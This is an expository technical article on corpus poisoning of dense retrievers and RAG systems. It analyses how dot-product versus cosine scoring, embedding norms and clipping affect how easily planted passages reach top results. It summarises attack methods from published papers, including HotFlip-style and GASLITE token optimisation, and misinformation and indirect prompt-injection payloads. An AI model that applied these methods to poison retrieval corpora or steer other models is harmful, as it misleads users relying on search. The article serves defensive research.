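# Embedding norms and the choice of similarity function in retrieval poisoning

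## How dense retrieval ranks passages and how attackers poison a corpus

Dense retrieval searches a collection of texts by comparing vectors. A neural network turns each passage and the user's query into lists of numbers called embeddings. The system then returns the passages whose embeddings score highest against the query's. Many search products work this way, as do many chatbots that look things up before they answer.

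Dense retrieval is vulnerable to corpus poisoning, in which someone who can add text to the collection (the corpus) writes passages that score highly for largely unrelated queries. How well this works depends partly on the similarity function, the formula the retriever uses to compare two embeddings. The two common choices are the dot product and cosine similarity. Attackers can exploit the dot product's dependence on vector length, which cosine similarity ignores.

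### From a query to the top k

Older search engines match words, so they struggle when a question and the passage that answers it use different ones. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings, where the passage with the answer uses the word "villain". A dense retriever can place the two texts close together because it has learned from many pairs of questions and passages that answer them.

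Their system, DPR, is typical of dense retrievers. Before any questions arrive, a passage encoder turns each passage in the corpus into a vector of 768 numbers, which the system stores. Their corpus was Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words each. When a question arrives, a second encoder embeds it, and the system retrieves the k passages with the highest scores, where k is typically 20 to 100.

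Computing the passage vectors in advance makes retrieval fast, but it means the score must be a simple function of two finished vectors. Karpukhin and colleagues tried several such functions, found that they performed about equally well, and chose the dot product because it was simpler. They compared accuracy on ordinary text. The encoders are also trained only on ordinary text, where they learn to score the passage paired with a question above other real passages. The training objective doesn't specify how to embed a string of unrelated word fragments.

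### Norm, dot product and cosine

The norm of an embedding is its length in the everyday geometric sense: square every number in the list, add up the squares, take the square root. The dot product of two embeddings multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. It also equals the product of three things, the query's norm, the passage's norm and the cosine of the angle between them:

$$q \cdot p = \lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert \cos\theta$$

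Cosine similarity keeps only the last factor. It runs from −1 to 1 and depends on direction alone.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to see the difference. Take a query with the embedding (3, 4), whose norm is 5, and two passages:

| Passage | Embedding | Norm | Dot product with query | Cosine with query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | 25 | 1.0 |
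| B | (10, 0) | 10 | 30 | 0.6 |

If passage A's embedding points in the same direction as the query's, and passage B's is about 53 degrees away but has twice the norm, the dot product ranks B above A, while cosine similarity does the reverse. If a system first scales every vector to norm 1, the dot product equals cosine similarity, so an operator can run cosine search on software that only computes dot products.

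### Passing the results to a language model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) connects a retriever to a language model. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They used DPR to find the top-scoring Wikipedia passages by dot product, joined each passage to the user's question, and gave the result to BART, a text generator. They ran BART once per passage and combined the probabilities. Later designs put several passages into the model together. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes an early one, Fusion-in-Decoder.

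Lewis and colleagues cited as an advantage that an operator can update the system's information by swapping the document index, without retraining. An attacker can use the same property to plant passages. The top k passages become part of the model's input, and nothing in the basic design separates planted passages from genuine ones.

### What the attacker does, and why

*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual form of corpus poisoning, in which the attacker adds a small number of passages to the corpus but does not change the retriever. In data poisoning, by contrast, the attacker corrupts the examples on which a model trains. Many corpora include text from sites where anyone can write, such as Wikipedia or Reddit, so it is reasonable to assume that an attacker can add a few passages.

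Most of the experiments also assume white-box access, meaning the attacker has the retriever's weights and can compute gradients through it. This is a stronger assumption, though a fair one for open models. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, point out that one small open retriever, MiniLM, had more than 300 million downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Their attacker cannot read the corpus, which in practice keeps changing.

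Access to the target model's weights matters because planted passages rarely work on other models. Zhong and colleagues measured success below 0.5% between closely related retrievers and none between different families. However, *TROPT* (2026), which presents a software framework for optimizing text against models, attacks proprietary embedding models through their public interfaces, using random search instead of gradients.

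The most obvious motive for poisoning a corpus is to spread misinformation. Zhong and colleagues began each planted passage with a capitalized claim that the government is poisoning people with chemtrails, and optimized only the words after it. Ten such passages put the claim in the top 20 results for 59.6% of test questions, most of which were unrelated to the claim.

Attackers can promote a product in the same way. Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and added ten advertisements for it to a corpus of 8.8 million passages. The plain advertisements never reached the top 10 for the phone-related test queries. After they appended optimized text to the advertisements, at least one reached the top 10 for 76.2% of those queries, about as often as passages mentioning the iPhone did. The retriever scored passages by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so vector length cannot explain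 the improvement.

A third motive is to deliver instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in text that a language model will later read, and the commands do nothing unless the retriever fetches that text for the right user. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a milder payload by adding ten passages with a hostile opinion of Harry Potter to the seven novels. They loaded the collection into OpenWebUI, an open-source chat application that gives the model the top three passages. The planted text reached the model for 65% of 20 questions, and 35% of the answers turned negative about the character. When they planted the opinion without optimized text, the figures were 5% and 0%. Retrieval was therefore the main obstacle here, but the answer turned negative in only about half the cases where the planted text reached the model.

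### Measuring success

The usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of test queries for which at least one attacker passage appears in the top k results. Zhong and colleagues set k to 20. Ben-Tov and Sharif mostly set it to 10, because a page of search results commonly shows ten, and call the metric "appeared@10". The attack does not use the test queries unless the attacker is assumed to know the exact query. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) still follows this protocol for retrievers built on large language models, with k at 20 and held-out queries.

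Corpus size considerably affects an attack's success rate, since a planted passage has to outrank everything else in the corpus. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) report a success rate of 80.92% for a single passage against the retriever ANCE, on a set of questions where Zhong and colleagues had achieved 1.0%. Their attack is stronger, but they also tested it on a random sample of 10,000 passages, while Zhong and colleagues used the full 2.7 million. Much of the gap probably comes from the smaller corpus.

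### The shared objective

Nearly all of these attacks pursue the same goal. The attacker holds a sample of queries Q and looks for a passage a with the highest average score against them:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E_q(q)\cdot E_p(a) = \arg\max_{a}\; \bar{q}\cdot E_p(a)$$

E_q and E_p are the query and passage encoders, and q̄ is the mean, or centroid, of the query embeddings. Zhong and colleagues used the first form. The second, which Ben-Tov and Sharif use, follows because a dot product distributes over a sum. It also takes much less computation. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) replaced batches of queries with their mean embedding and cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes, with little loss of success and, on some retrievers, a gain.

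The average score is a proxy for the attacker's actual goal, a high success rate. Ben-Tov and Sharif define the success rate as the share of queries for which the planted passage outscores the passage currently in k-th place. An attacker who cannot read the corpus does not know those threshold scores, and a yes-or-no count has no useful gradient, so they drop the thresholds and add up the similarities. A passage can then raise its average without raising its success rate, by scoring even higher on queries where it already ranks in the top k. In their tests, though, the average and the success rate on unseen queries rose together throughout the optimization.

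With the dot product, the attacker can raise this objective by turning the passage's embedding towards the centroid or by increasing the embedding's norm. Cosine similarity removes the second option. The passages that attackers find against dot-product retrievers often have embeddings with unusually large norms.

An attacker who can plant several passages uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to group queries with similar embeddings, then writes one passage for each group. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best possible grouping is NP-hard, so in practice attackers use an approximation.

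### Two attacks

A computer can calculate the ideal vector immediately, but the attacker has to plant text, which is harder to search for because it does not change smoothly. Zhong and colleagues adapted HotFlip, an earlier method for fooling text classifiers. Their attack starts from an ordinary passage, uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens (words or word fragments) would raise the score, checks the promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. The result is gibberish with some words related to the topic. For example, a passage optimized for a cluster of basketball questions contains "rookie", "bulls" and "baskets" among dozens of unrelated fragments. Li and colleagues reran the attack and found the results largely reproducible.

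GASLITE, which Ben-Tov and Sharif presented at the security conference CCS in 2025, belongs to the same family. It keeps the attacker's message fixed at the front of the passage and optimizes only a string appended to it, called the trigger. It makes better use of each gradient computation by changing several tokens per round. It also checks that the passage still works as text. Different token sequences can spell the same string, so a passage optimized as tokens may be split into different tokens once someone pastes it into a corpus. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute most of the earlier attack's poor performance in their single-query tests to this retokenization. Success rates measured directly on tokens, as in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, therefore somewhat overstate the attack's success.

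They test three settings, which differ in what the attacker knows about the queries:

- **One known query** ("Knows All"). The attacker has the exact wording and plants one passage for it.
- **Queries on one concept** ("Knows What"). The attacker wants to reach anyone asking about, say, vaccines or mortgages, and has half of the available queries on the subject. The other half serve as the test. The usual budget is ten passages, about 0.0001% of the corpus.
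- **Almost unknown queries** ("Knows [Almost] Nothing"). The attacker has some 25,000 queries on every sort of subject and has to reach about 7,000 others, with up to 100 passages. Zhong and colleagues worked in this setting.

The three settings differ greatly in difficulty. With a single known query, GASLITE ranked its passage first for every query on all nine retrievers tested. In the broad setting, 100 passages reached the top 10 for only 5% to 20% of queries on most retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif's explanation is that varied queries have embeddings spread over many directions, and one passage can point in only one. They consider the middle setting the realistic one, which seems right for an advertiser or a propagandist with a particular target.

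### The datasets and retrievers

Nearly every experiment uses two collections, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. Natural Questions pairs real Google queries with Wikipedia passages, and the version used here has 2.7 million passages and 3,452 test queries. MS MARCO consists of real search queries and 8.8 million web passages, with 6,980 test queries.

Most of the retrievers have around 110 million parameters. Li and colleagues state that all seven of their retrievers use the dot product, and Ben-Tov and Sharif list the similarity function for each of their nine.

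| Retriever | Description | Scoring rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPR-nq, DPR-mul | DPR trained on Natural Questions, or on several question sets | Dot product |
| Contriever | Trained without labelled queries | Dot product |
| Contriever-MS | Contriever with further training on MS MARCO | Dot product |
| ANCE | Built on the RoBERTa language model | Dot product |
| TAS-B | Trained by distillation from other models | Dot product |
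| Dragon+ | A stronger 2023 model | Dot product |
| mMPNet | Built on the MPNet language model | Dot product |
| aMPNet | Also built on MPNet | Cosine |
| E5 | Pre-trained on weakly labelled text pairs | Cosine |
| MiniLM | Small (23 million parameters) and very widely used | Cosine |
| GTR-T5 | Built on the encoder half of the T5 language model | Cosine |
| Arctic | Snowflake's embedding model | Cosine |

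*Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (2021) introduced Contriever, a retriever that needs no labelled data. It is the only one of Ben-Tov and Sharif's nine retrievers that was not trained on MS MARCO, and it is a frequent target in the attack literature. All five of the single-vector retrievers that Zhong and colleagues attacked use the dot product, and Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that this focus on dot-product models has biased the general view of how vulnerable dense retrieval is. The two MPNet models share a backbone and differ in scoring rule, but a gap in vulnerability between them would not isolate the effect of the rule, because they also build the final vector differently (aMPNet averages over all tokens, while mMPNet takes the vector of a single marker token).

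## What a large norm can do under each scoring rule

Suppose an attacker could give a passage an embedding with any norm and any direction. How much the norm would help depends greatly on the scoring rule, as can be shown with elementary geometry.

Suppose a query's embedding has norm 1. An honest passage that answers the query has norm 1.5 and a cosine of 0.8 with it. An attacker's passage has norm 6 but a cosine of only 0.3 with the query, an angle of about 73 degrees.

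| Scoring rule | Honest passage | Attacker's passage | Ranked first | Attacker's passage would win within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dot product | 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 | Attacker's | 78° |
| Dot product, norms clipped at 2 | 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | Honest | 53° |
| Cosine similarity | 0.8 | 0.3 | Honest | 37° |
| Squared Euclidean distance (lower is better) | 0.85 | 33.4 | Honest | No angle |

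The last column gives the largest angle to the query at which the attacker's passage, with its norm held at 6, would still outrank the honest one.

### The query's norm cancels out

In a dot product, the query's norm multiplies every passage's score by the same positive number, so it cannot change the passages' order. Feng and Watanabe (2026) state this as a proposition in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* and derive its consequences for normalization. An operator can normalize the queries, the passages, both or neither, but these four options produce only two rankings. Normalizing only the passages ranks them by cosine, the same as full cosine similarity, which normalizes both. Without passage normalization, the ranking is by norm times cosine, as in the plain dot product, so normalizing only the queries gives no protection against passages with large norms.

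The equivalence holds for a fixed set of embeddings. During training, however, the query norm changes the size of the gradients, so two models trained under equivalent rules end up with different embeddings.

Query norms also affect the attacker's objective. The centroid from the previous section averages raw query embeddings, so a query with a larger norm has more influence on the centroid, even though winning that query counts no more than winning any other. An attacker can avoid this by normalizing the query embeddings before averaging. From here on, the query has norm 1, with no loss of generality until the discussion of Euclidean distance.

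### The dot product: half of all directions

Let the attacker's passage have norm t and lie at an angle φ to the query. Its score is t cos φ. No honest passage can score more than M, the largest norm in the honest corpus, because a cosine is at most 1. The attacker's passage therefore ranks first whenever

$$t > \frac{M}{\cos\varphi}$$

Under dot-product scoring, an attacker's passage at any angle below 90 degrees to the query can rank first if its norm is large enough. It needs twice the largest honest norm at 60 degrees, 5.8 times at 80 degrees, and 57 times at 89 degrees. These figures are the worst case for the attacker, because they assume that the honest passage with the largest norm points in the same direction as the query. To enter the top k, the attacker's passage only has to outscore the passage in k-th place.

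When a query and a passage are at exactly 90 degrees, their dot product is zero whatever the passage's norm. Beyond 90 degrees it is negative, and a larger norm lowers it further. One passage can therefore rank first for at most the queries on its own side of a plane through the origin (a half-space). Ben-Tov and Sharif write that, in theory, a passage with a very large norm could reach the results for "any" query, which is slightly too strong. But if norms are unlimited, an attacker can add a second large-norm passage pointing the opposite way, and the two can rank first for every query that isn't exactly perpendicular to them.

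A single passage is enough if all the queries that users actually ask lie in one half-space. A lemma in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) gives the highest score that a single unit vector can guarantee against every query in a set of unit-norm queries. That score is the distance from the origin to the nearest point of the queries' convex hull (the set of all their weighted averages), provided this distance is above zero.

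If a unit vector scores at least m against every query, it also scores at least m against every weighted average of the queries, and these averages make up their convex hull. A vector shorter than m cannot score m against a unit vector, so every point in the hull is at least m from the origin. Conversely, suppose the hull's nearest point to the origin is at distance m, and take the unit vector pointing towards it. Every query must score at least m against this vector, because mixing a little of a lower-scoring query into the nearest point would give a point even nearer to the origin.

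Suppose passages are scored by dot product with unit-length queries, and some direction has a cosine of at least m with every query, where m is positive. Let M be the largest norm of any honest passage, so that no honest passage scores above M. A passage of norm t in that direction scores at least tm on every query, so it ranks first for all of them if t is greater than M/m. For 100 mutually perpendicular queries, the largest possible m is 1/√100, or 0.1. One passage with a little over ten times the largest honest norm would therefore rank first for all 100, although its cosine with each is only 0.1.

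If the hull contains the origin, m is zero and no half-space contains all the queries. If query directions were spread evenly at random in 768 dimensions, 768 queries would always fit in some half-space, 1,536 would fit about half the time, and 3,452, the number of test queries in Natural Questions, would practically never fit. Real embeddings often cluster in a narrow range of directions (anisotropy), which makes a shared half-space more likely.

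### What happens to the honest passages

Under dot-product scoring, if a passage's embedding is a weighted average of other passages' embeddings, its score for any query is the same weighted average of their scores, so at least one of them must score as high or higher. A passage inside the convex hull of the corpus can therefore never be the sole top result. *Stolen Probability* (2020) proved a version of this for language models, which also choose words by dot product. It showed that a word whose embedding lies inside the hull of the vocabulary can never be more probable than every word on the hull. *GRMR* (2020), a paper on picking representative items from a database, calls the points that rank first for at least one query extreme points. An attacker's long vector stretches the hull, and honest passages that used to be extreme points can end up inside it.

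Under inner product, even a perfect match can lose to a passage whose embedding has a larger norm, as passage A did in the previous section's example. Inner product does not guarantee that a vector is its own best match, a property that *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) calls coincidence.

Long vectors dominate dot-product search even without an attacker. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Proximity Graph based Maximum Inner Product Search*, ran 1,000 random queries on each of four collections of music, word and image vectors. The 5% of items with the largest norms filled between 87.5% and 100% of the top-10 places. Yet in the music collection, the item at the 95th percentile of norm was only 1.16 times as long as the median item. Liu and colleagues put the chance that a random vector outscores another at 0.56 when it is longer by that ratio and both scores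 are positive.

They attribute the gap to the size of the collections. To rank first, an item with a small norm has to outscore every item with a larger norm. It is at a slight disadvantage in each comparison, so it has almost no chance of winning thousands of them. They checked this by randomly sampling one of the image collections, and large-norm items made up a larger share of the results in the larger samples.

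In a corpus of millions, a norm moderately above the typical one should help an attacker considerably. But the legitimate passages already in the top k probably have large norms too, and the attacker has to outscore those rather than the typical passage. None of the four collections contains passage embeddings from a trained text retriever, whose norms may behave differently.

Approximate search doesn't seem to hinder the attacker either. Large systems often search by following links in a graph of items instead of scoring every item. In the graphs that Liu and colleagues built for dot-product search, the longest 5% of items had 3 to 20 times as many incoming links as the average item, and 81% to 100% of the scores computed during a search were for those items.

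### Cosine similarity: a cap

Under cosine similarity, t has no effect on the ranking. The attacker's passage ranks first only if its cosine with the query is higher than c, the highest cosine of any honest passage. If c is about the same for all queries, the passage ranks first for every query in a cap, the set of directions within a fixed angle of its own. For c = 0.8 that angle is about 37 degrees, so one passage cannot rank first for two queries more than 74 degrees apart.

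Under cosine similarity, one passage can reach a cosine of c with at most 1/c² mutually perpendicular queries, because its squared cosines with them add up to at most 1. That is one query if c is 0.8 and four if c is 0.5. A single long passage could win 100 perpendicular queries under the dot product, but reaching the same queries under cosine similarity would take 100 passages at c = 0.8 or 25 at c = 0.5. In terms of the lemma, the dot product only requires m to be above zero, while cosine similarity requires it to be above c.

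Ben-Tov and Sharif define the problem of placing several passages for unit-norm vectors. Without that restriction it would be trivial, since two opposite passages with large norms would win almost every query. Their proof that the problem is NP-hard violates the restriction, because it represents a passage that wins s perpendicular queries by a vector with a 1 for each query, whose norm is √s, not 1. The problem may well be NP-hard, but the printed proof doesn't establish it.

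### Why attackers raise the norm

Zhong and colleagues argued that an attacker should focus primarily on producing embeddings with large norms, because a passage's embedding cannot point in the same direction as every query in a wide set.

There is an algebraic limit on how closely a passage's direction can match a set of queries on average, but not on the passage's norm. The average cosine between a passage and a set of unit-norm queries is at most the length of the queries' mean vector. For a large set whose average pairwise cosine is ρ, that length is roughly √ρ. If ρ is 0.04, no passage can have an average cosine above about 0.2, however long the attacker optimizes it.

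"Primarily" is still stronger than the argument supports. Changing the direction of a passage's embedding so that its average cosine with the queries rises from 0.05 to 0.2 multiplies its average dot-product score by four, and so does quadrupling its norm. Both are worth pursuing until the average cosine nears its maximum. That maximum is higher when the queries share a topic, and direction alone may then be enough, as the successful attacks on cosine retrievers in the previous section show.

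### Partial normalization

Feng and Watanabe also trained retrievers whose scoring rules lie between the dot product and cosine similarity. These retrievers divide each passage embedding by its norm raised to a learned power γ. When γ is 0, the ranking is the same as with the dot product, and when γ is 1, it is the same as with cosine similarity. Training started with γ at 0.5, and the learned values they report ended within 0.003 of that value.

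Under partial normalization, an attacker's norm counts as t to the power 1 − γ, which is about the square root of t. In the example, the honest passage wins, 0.98 to 0.73, but the attacker can reverse this by raising the norm from 6 to about 10.7. Partial normalization therefore reduces the attacker's gain from a larger norm, whereas full normalization removes it.

### Clipping at a limit α

Norm clipping shortens every passage embedding longer than a limit α to exactly α and leaves the rest alone:

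$$\mathrm{clip}_\alpha(p) = p \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\alpha}{\lVert p \rVert}\right)$$

Zhong and colleagues proposed this defense for corpus poisoning, but their printed formula has the fraction upside down and would lengthen passage embeddings that are already long. Their description and results fit the version above.

Clipping limits the attacker's norm to α, so a large norm gives the attacker an advantage of at most a factor of α/N over an honest passage of norm N, and no advantage if N ≥ α. In the example, α is 2 and N is 1.5, so the factor is at most 1.33. The attacker's passage would need a cosine above 0.6 to beat the honest passage's 0.8, but its cosine is 0.3. Under the plain dot product, with a norm of 6, it needed a cosine above only 0.2. Clipping turns the half-space back into a cap, though a wider one than under cosine similarity.

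The remaining advantage is largest against honest passages with small norms. If the honest passage had norm 0.7 instead of 1.5, it would score 0.56, below the attacker's 0.6, even though the attacker's passage is much less aligned with the query.

How much clipping can limit an attacker without reordering honest passages depends on how much honest norms vary. Clipping below the smallest honest norm gives every embedding the same length, so the ranking is that of cosine similarity. Clipping at the largest honest norm keeps honest passages in order but leaves the attacker an advantage of up to M/N. If the largest honest norm is 1.2 times the smallest, that advantage is at most 1.2, and if the ratio is 5, it can reach 5. A norm filter with the same threshold leaves the same bound, since the attacker can stay just below it.

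### Euclidean distance

Some systems rank passages by how close their embeddings are to the query's. The squared distance expands to

$$\lVert q - p \rVert^2 = \lVert q \rVert^2 + \lVert p \rVert^2 - 2\, q \cdot p$$

The first term is the same for every passage, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The last term reduces the distance when the dot product is large, but the middle term increases it with the square of the passage's norm. At a fixed angle φ below 90 degrees, the distance is smallest when the passage's norm equals the query's norm times cos φ, which is never more than the query's norm. Any larger norm hurts the attacker. In the example, the attacker's best norm is 0.3, which gives a squared distance of 0.91. This is slightly more than the honest passage's 0.85, so the honest passage still ranks higher.

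If all passages have the same norm, the passage-norm term in the squared Euclidean distance is constant, so Euclidean distance ranks passages exactly as the dot product does, as *Asymmetric LSH (ALSH) for Sublinear Time Maximum Inner Product Search (MIPS)* (2014) points out. Once an operator normalizes the passages, all three scoring rules produce the same ranking.

Without that step, Euclidean distance is the only rule here whose ranking can change with the query's norm. A larger query norm increases the reward for a large dot product but not the penalty on passage norm. If the query in the example had a norm above about 28, the attacker's passage would be closer to it than the honest one. Euclidean distance therefore protects against large-norm passages only when query norms aren't much larger than passage norms.

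Euclidean distance also makes a different attack possible. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) describes an attack that places vectors near the centroid of the stored vectors, where there are almost no legitimate ones. These vectors are closer to most queries than the legitimate vectors are. If the embeddings have unit norm and are centred on the origin, the origin is at distance 1 from every unit-norm query, and a legitimate passage is closer only if its cosine with the query is above 0.5. A vector at the origin therefore outranks every legitimate passage below that cosine, whatever the query. In this case, an attacker would want an embedding with a very small norm. Normalizing each vector as it enters the database prevents this attack too, because no unit-norm vector can be at the origin.

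Search software that computes Euclidean distance or cosine similarity may still rank passages approximately as a dot product would. *Asymmetric Minwise Hashing* (2014) reviews methods that achieve this by transforming queries and stored vectors differently. With these methods, passages with large-norm embeddings keep the advantage they have under the dot product.

### Whether real text can reach such norms

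The algebra above assumes that an attacker can set an embedding's norm and direction freely, but the attacker controls only the wording. Rewording a passage to lengthen its embedding will usually change its direction too. The algebra also doesn't establish whether any text can produce a norm of 6 when legitimate passages have norms of 1.5.

An encoder's design can rule out a large norm. ANCE ends with layer normalization, which rescales a vector's entries to a standard spread and so keeps the norm within a narrow range. When Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked single known queries, their optimized text raised the average score on ANCE by about 3%, from 698 to 719. On Contriever, the average rose more than sevenfold, from 0.46 to 3.45. These scores combine norm and direction. The 3% gain was still enough for first place because the scores of legitimate passages on ANCE are just as close together.

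Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why attacks can reach large norms on Contriever but not on mMPNet, which also uses the dot product. One possible reason is that the two models build the final vector differently. Contriever averages the vectors of all tokens. The average can't be longer than the longest token vector, and it is much shorter when the vectors point in different directions and partly cancel. An attacker could therefore gain length by choosing tokens whose vectors point in similar directions. mMPNet uses only one token's vector, so an attacker can't gain length this way. This is a conjecture, and comparing these two models could not confirm it because they also differ in backbone and training.

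## Measured norms of optimized passages

On Contriever, attackers can write real text whose embedding norm is about five times that of an ordinary passage. The increase seems much smaller on other dot-product retrievers. These measurements come from three of the attack papers already described and cover only a few models.

### Norms of whole passages

Zhong and colleagues plotted the embedding norms of Wikipedia passages and of ten passages optimized against Contriever. Each optimized passage had 50 tokens and targeted one cluster of Natural Questions queries. The optimized passages had far larger norms than the Wikipedia passages. Zhong and colleagues used the plot's scale to choose clipping limits between 1.5 and 2.25 to test, which suggests that ordinary norms on Contriever are around that size.

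Li and colleagues measured norms for two retrievers in attacks on ArguAna, a collection of 8,674 arguments. They clustered the corpus passages and optimized each planted passage towards the mean embedding of a cluster, without using any queries. They pooled four attack sizes, from 0.01% to 0.5% of the corpus, with five random seeds each, for a total of a little under 300 planted passages per retriever.

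| Retriever | Mean norm, ordinary passages | Mean norm, optimized passages | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | 1.69 | 8.51 | 5.04 |
| Dragon+ | 65.65 | 70.87 | 1.08 |

Each model has its own scale, so only the ratios are comparable.

Text length could account for part of these ratios. The optimized passages had 50 tokens, while ArguAna's passages average 167 words, perhaps 200 tokens. Contriever averages its token vectors, and fewer vectors cancel each other less. If the token vectors all had the same norm and pointed in unrelated directions, the norm of their average would be proportional to 1/√n for n tokens, so a passage a quarter as long would have twice the norm, well short of the five times measured. The 8% gap on Dragon+ is small enough that length, or the strangeness of the text, might explain all of it. Measuring ordinary passages cut to 50 tokens would settle this.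 *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), which tests poisoned RAG systems, raises a similar concern about its own main setup, where the limit was 512 tokens for planted passages and 128 for ordinary ones.

Ben-Tov and Sharif plotted norms for the passages from their concept attacks, which covered eight concepts with up to ten passages each. The optimized passages again had larger norms than ordinary ones, and the attack succeeded more often on the retrievers where the norms were larger. Length is a less likely explanation for the larger norms here. Each passage consists of the attacker's message and 100 optimized tokens, a length they chose to keep the passages within the usual range for MS MARCO.

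Both papers treat the link between norm and vulnerability as a correlation. Li and colleagues call it an intuition to explore later, and Ben-Tov and Sharif leave the question of causation to future work. The retrievers also differ in training data, architecture and the spread of their embeddings, any of which could affect how easy they are to attack.

One of Ben-Tov and Sharif's simulations comes closer to isolating the effect of the norm. They simulated an ideal attack by placing a vector exactly in the direction of the query centroid, without generating any text. For dot-product retrievers, they set the vector's norm to the 99th percentile of ordinary passages. On Contriever-MS, optimized text did better than this vector in the concept attacks. They attribute the difference to norms outside the ordinary range. Direction may also have contributed, because the centroid is the best direction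 for the average score but not necessarily for the success rate.

### A lower bound from published scores

It is also possible to work out a minimum norm from scores alone. Ben-Tov and Sharif list the scores for one query to Contriever-MS, "Hopalong Cassidy's horse's name":

| Text | Dot product with the query |
| --- | --- |
| The query itself | 2.36 |
| Optimized passage | 4.29 |
| Genuine passage naming the horse | 1.97 |

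The same model embeds queries and passages, so the query's score with itself is its squared norm. The query's norm is about 1.53. Dividing the optimized passage's score by 1.53 gives 2.79, which is the passage's norm times its cosine with the query. A cosine is at most 1, so the passage's norm is at least 2.79. If the cosine were 0.7, the norm would be about 4.

Ben-Tov and Sharif report that a norm of 2 is among the largest for ordinary passages on this model. The optimized passage's norm is therefore at least 40% larger than that, even though the attacker only had to target a single known query. The same calculation for the genuine passage gives a norm of at least 1.28. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose this single example as an illustration, and the calculation cannot be repeated for the averages over their 50 test queries without the query norms.

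### Break-even cosines

Suppose an honest passage has norm N and cosine c with the query. An attacker's passage with norm t outranks it under the dot product if its own cosine is above

$$\frac{cN}{t}$$

With Li and colleagues' mean norms, this break-even cosine is as follows:

| Honest passage's cosine | Break-even on Contriever | Break-even on Dragon+ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
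| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.74 |

A legitimate passage with cosine similarity 0.5 to the query is 60 degrees from it. Because the attacker's passage has a larger norm, it can get the same dot-product score at a wider angle, up to 84 degrees on Contriever and 62 degrees on Dragon+.

The difference matters most to an attacker who wants to reach many unrelated queries. As the previous section showed, a passage can have a cosine of b with at most 1/b² mutually perpendicular queries. At the break-even cosines against an honest passage with a cosine of 0.5, that limit is about 100 queries on Contriever and four on Dragon+, the same as for an attacker with no norm advantage. Real queries are not perpendicular, but the contrast agrees with Li and colleagues' results on ArguAna. Their attack planted about one passage, or 0.01% of the corpus, and reached the top 20 for over 80% of queries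 on Contriever but had little effect on Dragon+.

These figures assume that the honest passage has an average norm. But an attacker must outrank relevant passages, and Feng and Watanabe report that on Contriever a passage's norm correlates with its relevance. If the honest passage, with its cosine of 0.5, had a norm of 2.25 instead of 1.69, the attacker's break-even cosine would rise from 0.10 to 0.13, still leaving the attacker a large advantage. The calculation gives only the cosine that a passage needs, and Li and colleagues do not report the cosines that their optimized passages reached.

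### Separating norm from direction

A rise in score is weak evidence about norms, because the score also depends on direction. In the attacks on single known queries, GASLITE raised the average score on mMPNet from 5.9 to 41.2, almost as steeply as on Contriever, although Ben-Tov and Sharif found that norms stay limited on mMPNet. The bare message is unrelated to the query, so its cosine starts low, and turning the embedding towards the query can multiply the score many times.

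Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested a better baseline, query stuffing, in which the attacker appends the query itself to the message. The embedding of such a passage already points in roughly the same direction as the query's. Because cosine scores ignore norms, the results on cosine retrievers show how much optimization can improve the direction beyond this baseline.

| Retriever | Scoring rule | Average score, copied query | Average score, GASLITE | Ratio |
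| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | Dot product | 1.41 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 1.62 | 3.65 | 2.25 |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 27.1 | 41.2 | 1.52 |
| ANCE | Dot product | 710 | 719 | 1.01 |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.59 |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1.58 |
| Arctic | Cosine | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.31 |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 0.79 | 0.96 | 1.22 |
| E5 | Cosine | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.10 |

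On the cosine retrievers, the score rises by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6. The ratio for mMPNet is within that range and close to that of the related model aMPNet, so a change in the embedding's direction alone could explain mMPNet's increase.

The two Contriever models are above the range. No cosine can exceed 1, so direction alone could multiply Contriever's score by 2.45 only if passages with a copied query had an average cosine of at most 0.41. The lowest average on the cosine retrievers was 0.60. Direction contributed a factor of at most 1.59 on those retrievers. If it contributed that much on the Contriever models, the norm must have contributed a further factor of 1.4 to 1.5. This estimate is rough because the embedding spaces differ and the scores are averages.

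### Why the models may differ

The previous section suggested that the difference between Contriever and mMPNet may come from how they build the final vector. Contriever averages the token vectors (mean pooling), while mMPNet uses the vector of one special token at the start of the text (CLS pooling). ANCE also takes one token's vector, then passes it through a linear layer before its final layer normalization.

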